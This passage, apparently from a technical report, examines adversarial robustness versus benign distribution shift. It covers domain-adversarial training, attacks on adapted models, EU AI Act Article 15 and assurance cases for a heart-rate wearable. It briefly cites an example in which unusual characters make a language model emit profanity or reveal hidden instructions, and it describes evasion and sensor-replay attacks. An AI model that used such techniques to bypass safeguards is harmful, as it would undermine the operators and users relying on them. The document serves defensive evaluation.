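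| Spread of features | 100% | 18.6% | 61.4% |
| Response to noise | 48.6% | 38.8% | 91.4% |
| Both combined | 100% | 81.8% | 100% |

The spread of features seemed to be enough to detect the ordinary attack. The adapted attack reduced that measure's detection rate to less than a fifth, while the combined test remained fairly reliable. This is encouraging for the combined test, though a different adaptive attack could still do better against it.

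An attacker can also hide among other users. When 10 images in a batch of 50 came from an ordinary attack and the rest were clean, the combined test raised the alarm 35% of the time. Larger batches would help, but more attacks would get through before the defender had enough images to run the test. False alarms are also a burden at scale. If the insurer ran a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on one batch a week from each of 10,000 honest customers, it could expect up to 500 false alarms a week.

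These false-alarm figures assume that inputs from honest customers come from the same distribution as the reference set. As Zhou and colleagues point out, the test detects any difference from clean data, not specifically attacks, so a benign shift that changes the same measurements can also set it off. A pulse sensor that drifts as it warms up might raise the same alarm as a customer who has altered his readings. If the insurer adds drifting signals to the reference set, honest customers will set off fewer alarms, but an attacker whose altered readings resemble drift will also be harder to detect.

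## Domain-adversarial training and what it protects against

A detector such as USAD works only if attacked inputs look different from clean ones inside the network. Domain-adversarial training aims for the opposite. It trains a model until a second network can no longer distinguish two sets of inputs by the model's internal representations of them. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, developed it to make a model work on unlabelled data from a new source, not to defend against attackers, as its name might suggest.

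Researchers call this problem *domain adaptation*. The *source domain* supplies inputs with correct answers, and the *target domain* supplies inputs without them. Suppose the wearable's maker wants a model that works on both healthy devices and returned devices whose accelerometers have stuck at one value. It has recordings from both, but it has true heart rates, measured with a chest strap, only for the healthy devices.

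### Three networks and a reversed gradient

The method splits the model into a *feature extractor*, which turns an input into a list of internal numbers, and a *label predictor*, which turns those numbers into an answer. It then adds a *domain classifier*, which takes the same internal numbers and guesses whether the input came from the source or the target. One round of training runs as follows:

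1. Take a batch of inputs, half from the source and half from the target.
2. Run all of them through the feature extractor.
3. Run the source features through the label predictor and compute the label loss, which measures how wrong its answers are.
4. Run all the features through the domain classifier and compute the domain loss, which measures how wrong its guesses are.
5. Adjust the label predictor to lower the label loss, and the domain classifier to lower the domain loss.
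6. Adjust the feature extractor to lower the label loss and *raise* the domain loss.

In symbols, the objective is

E = label loss − λ × domain loss

The feature extractor and the label predictor minimise E, while the domain classifier maximises it. The weight λ sets how much matching the domains counts relative to accuracy on the source domain.

Standard training software only lowers losses, so Ganin and colleagues insert a *gradient-reversal layer* between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer passes features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back. In the earlier *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), it multiplies the gradient by −λ, so the layer also applies the domain loss's weight. For example, if raising one parameter in the feature extractor would increase the label loss at a rate of 0.1 and the domain loss at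 a rate of 0.4, ordinary training on both losses would lower that parameter. With the reversal and λ = 1, the combined gradient is 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, so the update raises it. This sacrifices a little accuracy on the source domain to make the domains harder to tell apart.

In the image experiments, λ rises gradually from 0 to 1 during training because the domain classifier's signal is noisy at first. It reaches 0.46 after a tenth of the run and 0.99 halfway through. After training, developers can discard the domain classifier and use the other two parts as an ordinary network.

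The benefit varies widely. With computer-generated digits as the source and photographs of house numbers as the target, the method closed almost 80% of the gap between a network trained only on the source and one trained with target labels. On Amazon reviews, where a model might train on book reviews and be tested on reviews of kitchen appliances, accuracy averaged 76.3% over twelve pairs of domains, compared with 76.1% for the same network without the adaptation. Neither experiment used test inputs altered to make the model fail.

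### Two kinds of opponent

Adversarial training and domain-adversarial training both set up a contest during training, but the opponents have little in common.

| | Adversarial training | Domain-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | An attack such as PGD | The domain classifier |
| What it controls | The input, within the perturbation set | Its own weights |
| What counts as success for it | A wrong answer from the model | A right guess about an input's origin |
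| When it acts | During training, in place of a later attacker | During training only |
| Data needed | Labelled inputs and a threat model | Labelled source inputs and unlabelled target inputs |
| Aim | Right answers under every permitted change | A low average error on the target domain |

The domain classifier tries to tell healthy devices from returned ones, and when it guesses right, the feature extractor learns to hide the difference. The classifier never changes a pulse reading. Someone with a modified wearable doesn't care about the difference between those devices and looks for a change to the reading that raises the estimate. The training objective doesn't penalise the model if such a change exists close to a clean input.

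### The bound on target error

The method rests on a theory that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, and their earlier papers developed. Its central result limits how many errors a model can make on the target. For a two-class model *h*, let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be its error rates on the source and the target. Let J be the best joint error, the lowest value of ε_S + ε_T that any single model of the same type can reach. The distance *d* between the domains is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of such models, between how often the two disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. Then, apart from a term for the limited size of the samples,

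ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + J

The proof takes three steps, with h* for the model that reaches J:

1. If *h* is wrong on a target input, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus the rate at which they disagree on the target.
2. By the definition of *d*, they disagree on the target at most ½d more often than on the source.
3. When they disagree on a source input, at least one of them is wrong. So they disagree on the source at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

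The target error is at most the sum of the source error, ½d and the best joint error. If these are 3%, 4% and 2%, the target error is at most 9%.

Domain-adversarial training is designed to shrink the first two terms. The formula 2 × (1 − 2*e*), where *e* is the domain classifier's error rate, gives a rough estimate of a simpler version of the distance. The estimate is 1.6 when the error rate is 10% and zero when it is 50%, the rate expected from guessing. The bound is only an upper limit, so a large distance doesn't necessarily mean a large error on the target domain. Ganin and colleagues found that one older adaptation method increased the distance between product types in the Amazon reviews but still improved accuracy.

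Every quantity in the bound is an average over a distribution that does not depend on the maker's final model. An attacker, however, chooses his inputs after seeing the model. A target error of 9% may be acceptable across all returned devices, but the attacker needs only one window that works. Even a target error of zero would not stop him, because the model can still make errors on inputs that the target distribution never produces.

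The bound still holds for each model if the attacked windows are made the target domain, but it may be too loose to be useful. Suppose the attack fools *h* on every window, while h* is right on all of them. The two models then disagree on every attacked window. If they hardly ever disagree on clean windows, ½d is close to 1, and the bound allows an error rate of 100%. Nobody could have measured this distance from unlabelled recordings collected before training, because the attack on *h* did not yet exist.

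### When matched features give wrong answers

Domain-adversarial training can also fail on the benign target it was designed for. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) constructs an example in which each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and belong to class 1 if they are above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and belong to class 1 if they are below 1½. The simple rule "class 1 between −½ and 1½" is right on both domains.

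Now suppose the feature extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both sets of features are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no domain classifier can do better than chance. But class 1 is the upper half of the range for source inputs and the lower half for target inputs. Any label a predictor assigns to a feature value is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its source and target error rates add up to 100%. A predictor that is perfect on the source is wrong on every target input.

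The bound still holds, because the feature extractor has raised the best joint error J from 0 to 1. The training objective does not include J, and *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) notes that this kind of term is intractable in practice because it depends on the missing target labels. Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound whose last term is the disagreement between the two domains' correct labelling rules, so a guarantee requires those rules to be close as well.

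A second problem arises when the correct labels are distributed differently in the two domains. Suppose a simpler model predicts only whether the wearer is exercising, which is true of half the windows from healthy devices but only a tenth of those from returned ones. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, the model must predict "exercising" equally often in both. If it does so for half the windows, it is wrong on at least 40% of those from returned devices, and if it does so for a tenth, it is wrong on at least 40% of those from healthy devices. Whatever the proportion, the two error rates add up to at least 40%.

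Zhao and colleagues give a more general lower limit, which also covers features that match only partly:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ × (distance between label distributions − distance between feature distributions)²

The formula applies when the first distance is at least as large as the second. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the exercise example, the formula gives a lower limit on the error of only about 7%, which is far from tight. But when the label distributions differ, matching the features more closely raises the lower limit. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods which match features and minimise source error are "fundamentally flawed" in this situation.

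Experiments by Zhao and colleagues fit the theory. They trained domain-adversarial networks on four pairs drawn from three collections of digits, with some digits more common in one collection of each pair than in the other. Target accuracy rose quickly, in fewer than ten iterations, then gradually fell, even though source training accuracy kept rising. Without target labels, an engineer can't tell when target accuracy has peaked. Ganin and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for their smaller networks, which is to label the target data with the model's own predictions, use those labels to train a second model from target to source, and test that model on labelled source data.

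### The stuck accelerometer

Suppose the wearable's maker adapts its model successfully. A simplified model has two features, one from the pulse sensor and one from the accelerometer, each a rough estimate of heart rate in beats per minute. The original model averages them.

On the returned devices, the accelerometer is stuck at a value that corresponds to a heart rate of 100 beats per minute. For a wearer whose heart beats at 60, the original model estimates 80. The constant value also identifies a returned device almost every time, so any feature that uses the accelerometer helps the domain classifier. The easiest way to match the two domains is to ignore the accelerometer and rely on the pulse alone. The adapted model then correctly estimates 60 and does much better on a benign test with returned devices.

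The adapted model is also easier to attack. The man wants to raise the estimate by 75, from 65 to 140. With the original model, he has to raise the pulse feature by 150, because the accelerometer supplies half the estimate, but with the adapted model he has to raise it by only 75. The domain classifier does not reveal this weakness, because it still cannot distinguish healthy devices from returned ones.

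If the pulse sensors had stuck instead, the adapted model might have learned to ignore the pulse channel. The man's alterations would then have had no effect, but only because he happened to alter the broken channel. The maker would have lost the use of its best sensor, and an attacker who could write to the acceleration channels would have faced a model that depended on them more.

The example is invented, and a real network doesn't have to drop a whole channel. If the accelerometer had a constant bias instead of being stuck, the feature extractor could keep the changes within a window, which a constant bias doesn't affect. The information it discards depends on how the two sets of recordings differ, not on what an attacker can do.

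### Attacks on domain-adapted models

Zhang, Zhou and Zhang (2021) attacked domain-adapted image classifiers in *On the Robustness of Domain Adaption to Adversarial Attacks*. One of their test datasets was Office-31, which has 4,652 images of objects in 31 categories from three domains. The three domains form six source-target pairs, counting each direction separately.

They compared three methods. DANN is the method of Ganin and colleagues. CDAN refines it by also giving the domain classifier the predicted class. DAN has no domain classifier and directly reduces a statistical distance between the features. The attack took 40 gradient steps at a strength of 0.05, which changed the pictures noticeably less than the higher settings that made them blurry. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong class, and a targeted one aims for the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The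 table gives average accuracy over the six pairs.

| Method | Clean target images | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 81.88% | 41.17% | 35.20% |
| DANN | 84.07% | 34.83% | 27.99% |
| CDAN | 87.67% | 39.06% | 28.85% |

Under the benign shift in one pair, DANN classified every clean target image correctly, but the untargeted attack reduced its accuracy on that pair to 30.12%.

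The true robust accuracies are probably lower than these. Any successful targeted attack also makes the model err, so a thorough untargeted attack should lower accuracy at least as much. The untargeted attack here lowered it less. It also used the model's own predictions in place of true labels. If the model is already wrong about an image, pushing it away from its prediction may correct the error.

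An attacker didn't need access to the model either. Images altered to fool CDAN reduced DANN's accuracy to 35.17%, almost the same accuracy as under a direct attack on DANN.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that methods with a domain classifier, such as DANN, are less robust than methods that directly reduce the distance between domains, such as DAN. Three methods are too few to establish this, and CDAN, which also uses a domain classifier, came within about two points of DAN under the untargeted attack. Their tables include no network without adaptation, so we cannot tell from them whether adaptation makes a model easier or harder to attack. The results do show that a model can be accurate after adaptation and still be inaccurate under attack.

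Training on attacked images helped much more. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly attacked CDAN, added the altered images to the training data and trained a new model. Its accuracy on images from the targeted attack rose from 28.85% to 67.31%, but its accuracy on clean images fell from 87.67% to 78.92%.

### Attacked inputs as the second domain

Domain adaptation can contribute to a defence if the target domain consists of attacked inputs. The trainer then attacks the model during training, as in adversarial training, and also tries to make the features of clean and attacked images match. Each attacked image keeps the label of its original, so the trainer knows all the labels, and their distribution is the same in both domains. This avoids one difficulty that Zhao and colleagues identified, which arises when the label distributions differ.

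Song, Wang and colleagues (2018) proposed such a method, ATDA, in *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation*. It looks at the scores the network gives each class just before its final answer, and penalises differences between clean and attacked images in the average scores and in how the scores vary together. It does not use a domain classifier. Another term uses the labels to pull images of the same class together and push different classes apart. To save time, ATDA trains on images attacked with FGSM, which takes a single large step where PGD takes many small ones.

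The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, with changes of up to 4/255, half the usual limit. Song and colleagues also combined the matching with training on PGD images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.9% | 0.5% |
| On FGSM images | 86.2% | 49.5% |
| On FGSM images, with matching (ATDA) | 84.8% | 58.1% |
| On PGD images | 83.4% | 53.0% |
| On PGD images, with matching | 83.4% | 60.2% |

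Training on attacked images accounts for about 50 points of the improvement, and the matching accounts for another seven to nine. Song and colleagues used the matching only together with training on attacked images, so these figures do not show what the matching would achieve alone.

On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, the matching produced a much larger apparent gain, but most of it made up for a weak training attack. Training on FGSM images gave 88.8% accuracy under FGSM but only 7.4% under PGD, so the model had learned to resist only the attack it was trained on. Adding the matching (ATDA) raised the PGD figure to 68.6%. Training on PGD images without the matching gave 76.5%, and adding the matching lowered that to 75.5%. On a collection of pictures of house numbers, both versions of PGD training failed to learn and stayed at 19.6% even on clean images.

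Song and colleagues tested ATDA with FGSM, PGD and two other standard attacks, and with adversarial images generated on another model. None of these attacks was adapted to ATDA. A later test on CIFAR-10 used AutoAttack, a larger network and the usual perturbation limit of about 8/255. ATDA was 40.08% accurate in that test, compared with 51.52% for ordinary PGD training.

That test comes from Levi, Attias and Kontorovich (2021), in *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning*, who were proposing a rival method, DIAL. DIAL takes over the domain classifier and the gradient-reversal layer from Ganin and colleagues, with clean images as the source and PGD-attacked images as the target. Its objective is

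E = label loss on clean images + λ × loss on attacked images − r × domain loss

where *r* plays the part that λ had in the original method. The three versions of DIAL differ mainly in how they treat attacked images. The first uses their labels, as ordinary adversarial training does. The second follows TRADES, an established method that penalises differences between the network's outputs for a clean image and its attacked copy. The third adds small harmful changes to the network's weights during training. The table pairs each version with its closest counterpart without a domain classifier, again on CIFAR-10.

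| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.43% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD training | 85.10% | 56.28% | 51.52% |
| DIAL, first version | 89.59% | 54.31% | 49.85% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.60% | 53.08% |
| DIAL, second version | 85.25% | 58.43% | 53.75% |
| TRADES with weight changes | 85.36% | 59.27% | 56.17% |
| DIAL, third version | 85.91% | 61.10% | 56.78% |

Training on attacked images again accounts for nearly all of the improvement, raising accuracy under AutoAttack from zero to more than 50%. The domain classifier adds 0.6 to 0.7 points in the second and third versions. Under the weaker PGD attack it seems to add 1.8 points in each, so more than half of that gain disappears under AutoAttack.

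The first version is harder to judge. It is 1.7 points less accurate than PGD training under AutoAttack but 4.5 points more accurate on clean images. PGD training uses only attacked images, whereas DIAL also trains on clean ones, which probably explains part of the difference. To isolate the effect of the domain classifier, Levi and colleagues switched off only that classifier. They found that it improved the first version's accuracy by 1.8 points on clean images and 2.5 points under PGD. They do not report the same comparison under AutoAttack.

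On house-number images, the second version reached 51.00% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 45.25% for PGD training. This was the largest gain on any of the colour-image datasets tested, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the domain classifier, because the second version also uses a loss taken from TRADES.

Levi and colleagues tested DIAL more thoroughly than Song and colleagues had tested ATDA. They used PGD with up to 1,000 steps, AutoAttack and transferred attacks. They describe no attack designed specifically against DIAL, but one is less necessary than for many defences because the domain classifier is not used after training, so an attacker faces an ordinary network with usable gradients. Transferred attacks were also far less effective than attacks on the model itself, whereas testers expect the opposite when a defence hides its gradients.

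The justification for the method is a version of the domain-adaptation bound in which the target distribution consists of attacked images. If every image in that distribution carried the permitted change most harmful to the finished model, the average error on it would equal the worst-case error that a security claim concerns. In practice, PGD generates the images and may miss the most harmful change. The target distribution also shifts as the model's weights change after each round, so the model never trains on the final version of that distribution. The bound therefore explains why matching the features might help, but it doesn't certify the model's robustness on any image.

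Qian and colleagues (2021) generated their training images by attacking both the model and a domain classifier, according to Levi and colleagues.

### Other meanings of "adversarial"

In each of the following terms, "adversarial" refers to a different opponent.

| Term | Opponent | Does anyone alter inputs to cause errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | An attacker | Yes |
| Adversarial training | An attack that the trainer runs | Yes, during training |
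| Domain-adversarial training | A network that guesses where inputs came from | No |
| Generative adversarial network | A network that separates real data from generated data | No |
| "Natural adversarial examples" in ImageNet-A | The classifier used to select the photographs | No |

Domain-adversarial training is most closely related to generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces artificial data, such as pictures of faces, and a second learns to distinguish it from real data. Ganin and colleagues point out that both methods measure the difference between two distributions in much the same way, though a GAN's purpose is to generate new samples. A developer who says a model had "adversarial" training may mean either of these methods or training on attacked inputs, so a buyer concerned about security has to ask whether an attack altered the training inputs, and within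 what limits.

ImageNet-A is a set of unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and it involves no contest during training. An attacker limited to existing photographs could select them in the same way, but a model's score on ImageNet-A is little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who can change the pixels of an easy photograph.

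## What evidence a security claim needs

When a buyer asks about security, a supplier may answer with a test score measured under benign distribution shift. The score is evidence of security, but how strong it is depends on how many insecure models would have scored just as well.

### What a pass is worth

A result supports a claim to the extent that the result is more likely if the claim is true than if the claim is false. The ratio of these two probabilities is the *likelihood ratio*. If it is 1, the result is not evidence for or against the claim, however good the score is.

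Suppose the insurer calls a heart-rate model secure if no change that its threat model permits can raise the estimate for any resting wearer in the test set to 140. All the numbers in this example are invented. Before any test, the insurer gives the model a 10% chance of being secure. It also believes that 95% of secure models and 60% of insecure ones pass a certain benign stress test. Among 1,000 such models, the results would be:

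| Result | Secure models | Insecure models | Share that are secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 95 | 540 | 15.0% |
| Fail | 5 | 360 | 1.4% |

A pass raises the probability that the model is secure from 10% to about 15%, and a failure lowers it to about 1.4%. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6, for a pass and 0.05 ÷ 0.40, or one eighth, for a failure. A failure is much stronger evidence because it is rare among secure models, while a pass is common among both secure and insecure models.

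A different starting probability changes the results a lot. If the insurer had started at 50%, a pass would have raised the probability to 61% and a failure would have lowered it to 11%.

The pass rates of secure and insecure models matter just as much. If suppliers train their models on the faults in the test, perhaps 95% of insecure models will pass too, and a pass is then no evidence of security. The corruption-trained networks in *OODRobustBench* were of this kind. Fewer than 95% of secure models can pass, since adversarial training lowered accuracy in fog and low contrast. If only 40% of secure models passed a fog test that 60% of insecure ones passed, a pass would lower the probability of security from 10% to 7%.

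More tests of the same sort add less evidence than they seem to. Ten passes would raise the probability that the model is secure from 10% to 92% if each test had the pass rates in the example and the results were independent among secure models and among insecure ones. But a model trained on sensor faults will probably pass all ten tests for the same reason, so the tenth pass gives the insurer almost no evidence beyond the first.

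An attack on the model can be much better evidence. By the insurer's definition, a secure model withstands every permitted attack, so one successful attack refutes the claim. If an attack breaks 95% of insecure models, a model that withstands it has a 69% chance of being secure. If the attack breaks only half of them, the chance is 18%, hardly better than after the benign test. A standard attack may break even fewer insecure models if their defences hide their gradients, so the insurer needs to know how well an attack was adapted to the model to interpret its failure.

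### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets separate duties for "high-risk" systems to tolerate faults and to resist attackers. A system is high-risk if it is used in certain sensitive areas, or if it is a certain kind of regulated product or helps to keep one safe. One of these areas is risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, so the heart-rate model could well qualify if the insurer used it to set premiums. It might not if the insurer used it only to pay small rewards for exercise.

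On the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 1 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. It lists adversarial examples, poisoned training data and theft of confidential information among the attacks that technical measures should address where appropriate.

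Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, match paragraph 4 to what machine-learning researchers call non-adversarial robustness, and paragraph 5 to adversarial robustness. A stuck accelerometer therefore falls under paragraph 4 and the modified wearable under paragraph 5. The man probably counts as an unauthorised third party even though the device is his own, because he is neither the maker nor the insurer and nobody authorised him to alter the readings.

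Paragraph 4 suggests redundancy, such as backup systems, as one way to achieve robustness. A second pulse sensor would count under paragraph 4, but not under paragraph 5 if the man can write to both sensors.

The two duties also differ in strength, since systems must be "as resilient as possible" to faults but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues read this as a slightly lower standard for attacks, perhaps because a provider has less control over what attackers do. A lower standard would affect how much protection the law demands, but it gives a provider no reason to offer fault tests as evidence of resistance to attack.

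### Where the legal terms overlap

The AI Act does not define robustness, and other EU law defines cybersecurity more broadly than Article 15 uses the word. Nolte and colleagues point out that the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 covers both intentional and unintentional threats. A certificate under that Act can count towards the cybersecurity duty in Article 15, as far as it covers the same requirements. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes a similar route through the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements. But a certificate that covers only secure updates and encrypted connections is no evidence that the model withstands the man's altered readings, so a buyer has to check whether it also covers adversarial examples.

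The Act is also internally inconsistent. Recital 27, part of its explanatory preamble, puts resistance to attempts to alter a system under "technical robustness". Nolte and colleagues think this is left over from 2019 ethics guidelines, which did not separate robustness from cybersecurity. They also find that "model flaws", which paragraph 5 lists beside adversarial examples, has no established meaning in machine learning.

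Later guides to the Act differ on whether to separate robustness from security against attacks. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) lists lack of robustness and vulnerability to attacks as separate sources of risk. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) puts data drift, adversarial attacks and component malfunctions together under "technical robustness and safety". For resilience and reliability, it proposes stress tests, drift checks and fault injection. An assessor who approved everything under that heading based on those three checks would have no evidence about attacks.

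The 2026 regulation postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas of use, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by product legislation. One stated reason for the delay is that the technical standards were late.

### European standards in October 2026

Article 15 leaves tests, metrics and pass marks to harmonised standards, and the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, for separate specifications on robustness and cybersecurity. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, once a standard is published, the Commission reviews it against the Act and, if satisfied, has it listed in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a provider who follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

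Neither specification was ready by the summer of 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July overview from Luxembourg, lists a published standard for quality management but shows the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, as still in development. The draft went out for comment in May, and publication is planned for January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* entry. The draft covers adversarial examples and, according to the summary from DIN, the German standards body, will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves a given security goal.

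Work on robustness is at an earlier stage. In May 2025, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* project covered robustness and accuracy together in Part 2. By July 2026, Part 2 dealt with transparency, and in August DIN recorded the start of a separate Part 5 for robustness. A provider may therefore have an official standard for attacks before it has one for faults.

CEN and CENELEC (2025) have sped up the work by letting AI standards skip the final vote if the consultation goes well. Comments from the consultation are then left for the next version. This is reasonable when the alternative is no standard, but the first edition may contain gaps that reviewers have already pointed out.

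### ISO and NIST definitions

International standards often use "robustness" for both performance under benign shift and resistance to attack. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) report that ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a technical report on neural networks, defines it as a system's ability to maintain its performance under any circumstances. Taken literally, this definition includes attacks of every size, so no useful model could meet it. ISO/IEC 25059 lists adversarial data together with invalid data, interference and environmental conditions. A supplier who calls a model robust in the ISO sense could have tested it under any of these conditions, not necessarily with adversarial data.

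Tamponi and colleagues therefore ask that any claim specify which aspect of performance should stay stable and against which changes. In their example, resistance to attack is vital for a self-driving car but may not matter to an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus. They doubt that general standards can settle such choices and want additional standards for particular uses.

The US agency NIST separates the properties more clearly. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) places robustness under "valid and reliable" and lists "secure and resilient" separately. The two headings still overlap, because the framework relates resilience to robustness and extends resilience to adversarial use. NIST's 2025 taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, covers only attacks. It sorts them by the kind of system, the stage of its life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge,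 which are the elements of a threat model. Under this taxonomy, the man with the wearable carries out an evasion attack because he changes the inputs of a trained model, while a sensor that drifts as it warms up is not covered.

### Assurance cases

With so little agreement on terms, a provider needs to write down exactly what it claims and why the tests support it. Safety engineers do this in an *assurance case*, which consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence is enough.

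*Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues, 2024) sketches an assurance case for Article 15(5). It uses a standard notation that draws claims, lines of argument and evidence as linked boxes, and includes a box for counterclaims, where a critic can record why the argument might fail. In the paper's example, certain unusual characters can make a language model produce profanity or reveal hidden instructions. The provider might filter out prompts with those characters, refine the filter as it learns more, and finally retrain the model.

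An obvious counterclaim for the filter is that, if the provider tested it only on known characters, an attacker who knows the list will try others. The sketch is a work in progress, and people have to write and update such arguments by hand, which is a burden when new attacks appear every month. But the format makes it easier to notice when a noise test is used to support a claim about attackers.

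Three cases for the heart-rate model show how different the evidence can be.

### Claim 1: the model tolerates sensor faults

- Claim: when one sensor has a fault of a kind and strength that occurs in service, the estimate is within 10 beats per minute of the truth in at least 90% of windows.
- Argument: the tests reproduce the faults in the proportions in which they occur.
- Evidence: repair records that show these proportions; simulated faults on every channel, weighted to match; and recordings from returned devices, with true heart rates from a chest strap, to check that the simulations are realistic.

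The faults in MuViS-C are a good start, but the maker would have to add falling offsets and weakened signals, which MuViS-C's formulas leave out. Suppose the maker then tests one window from each of 1,000 wearers, and the estimate is off by more than 10 for 80 of them. The failure rate is 8%, with a 95% upper limit of about 9.6%, so the result narrowly supports the claim.

Current models seem able to meet the claim. ModernTCN had an average error of 5.3 beats per minute under the benchmark's faults. If its errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5.3, about 6% would exceed 10 beats per minute. Domain-adversarial training on recordings from returned devices might reduce these errors.

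An attack on the pulse channel has no bearing on the maker's claim that the model tolerates faults. That claim can still be true if the attack succeeds.

### Claim 2: an attacker who controls the pulse sensor fails

- Claim: someone who controls only the pulse channel, and who knows the model and the insurer's checks, can raise a resting wearer's estimate to 140 in at most 1% of windows.
- Argument: the checks reject any change of more than 0.3 standard deviations to a reading, and smaller changes are almost never enough.
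- Evidence: attempts to get larger changes past the checks; attacks within the limit that aim for a high estimate; and certificates for as many windows as possible.

The attacks should include PGD from many starting points, a gradient-free search, and a method adapted to any defence in the product. The tester should repeat them on windows from a drifting sensor, because image classifiers became easier to attack under benign shift. Even if every attack fails on each of 1,000 windows, the claim is still unproven. Proving it for those windows would require certificates for 990 of them, and randomized smoothing would probably need too much noise to provide them.

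The first half of the argument is probably the weakest, because a pulse recording from a real run would get past a check on that channel alone, however robust the model is to small changes.

The maker could change the design to calculate a second estimate from the other five channels and cap the final estimate at 30 beats per minute above it. The man cannot change the second estimate, so he can get a final estimate of 140 only if the second is at least 110. This limit holds for every possible pulse signal, so nobody needs to search for the worst one.

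The remaining risk is that the other five channels happen to suggest 110 or more while the wearer is resting. A benign test can measure how often this happens. If it happens in one window in 10,000, and the man submits one window every evening for a year, he has a 3.6% chance of at least one success. If he can see the second estimate and choose when to submit, he can wait for the error, so the maker should also limit how many windows he may choose from. The claim does not cover shaking his wrist, because that also influences the accelerometer.

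### Claim 3: an attacker who controls every sensor fails

- Claim: someone who can write to all six channels cannot collect a reward for exercise that he has not done.
- Argument: the insurer accepts only fresh readings that come directly from genuine sensors.
- Evidence: attempts to replay, alter and forge readings; attempts to extract secret keys from the device; and an independent review of the protocol.

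The evidence contains no robustness test of the model because none would help. The man can record all six channels during one real run and play them back every evening. A model that correctly outputs 140 for the run will also output 140 for the replay, because the inputs are identical even though he is now sitting on a sofa. Even a certificate covering every small change to the recording would only guarantee that the model keeps giving the answer he wants.

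The defence has to be outside the network. Each sensor could send its readings with a message authentication code computed from those readings and a fresh random number from the insurer. An altered reading would fail the check, and so would an old recording, because its code was computed from a different random number. The sensors would have to keep the key in hardware that the owner can't read, since he has already shown that he can modify the software.

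Authentic readings can still be misleading. A flashing light held against an optical pulse sensor would produce false readings that pass authentication, and someone more active than the policyholder could wear the device. If the insurer cares about these tricks, it needs a wider claim and further evidence, such as evidence of who is wearing the device.

### Benign tests in a security argument

Benign tests can support security arguments, most obviously as a first screen that takes little effort. In the invented example, the test removed 365 of 1,000 models before anyone had to attack them, including 5 of the 100 secure ones. If a model fails under a change that the threat model permits, evaluators can reject it without attacking it. Other failures need more careful interpretation, since the adversarially trained digit classifier would have failed a noise test despite its gain in adversarial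 robustness.

Benign tests can also show whether a defence has ruined the product. A model that always answers 70 will never report 140 for a cheat, but it will also be wrong for an honest customer whose heart rate is 140. The cap on the final estimate has a milder form of this fault. On an exercise bike, an honest customer's heart may beat at 150 while his wrist barely moves. If the other channels suggest 80, the cap holds his estimate at 110 and he gets no reward. The maker should therefore test every defence on clean data, on the faults in claim 1 and on unusual but honest users, and report the results alongside those under attack. Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity together, so a provider can't sacrifice one for another without disclosing it.

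A benign test can serve as the attack when the attacker can cause only the faults on the list. For example, a customer might be unable to write any data but able to disconnect sensors before a window begins. With six sensors, he has 63 ways to disconnect at least one. The tester can try all 63 on every window to measure adversarial robustness on those windows exactly.

The tester has to change the scoring, though, and count a window as a failure if any of the 63 settings makes the model fail on it. Suppose each setting makes the model fail on a different 1% of windows. The average failure rate is 1%, but a customer who picks the right setting for each window can make the model fail on 63% of them.

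The list must also be complete. A test at 20 severities does not cover a customer who can loosen his strap by any amount, because errors may occur at severities between those tested. Even disconnections can be too numerous to test them all if he can choose when each sensor drops out. With 512 time steps and six sensors, he has about 18 quadrillion options, so the tester has to go back to searching for the worst one.
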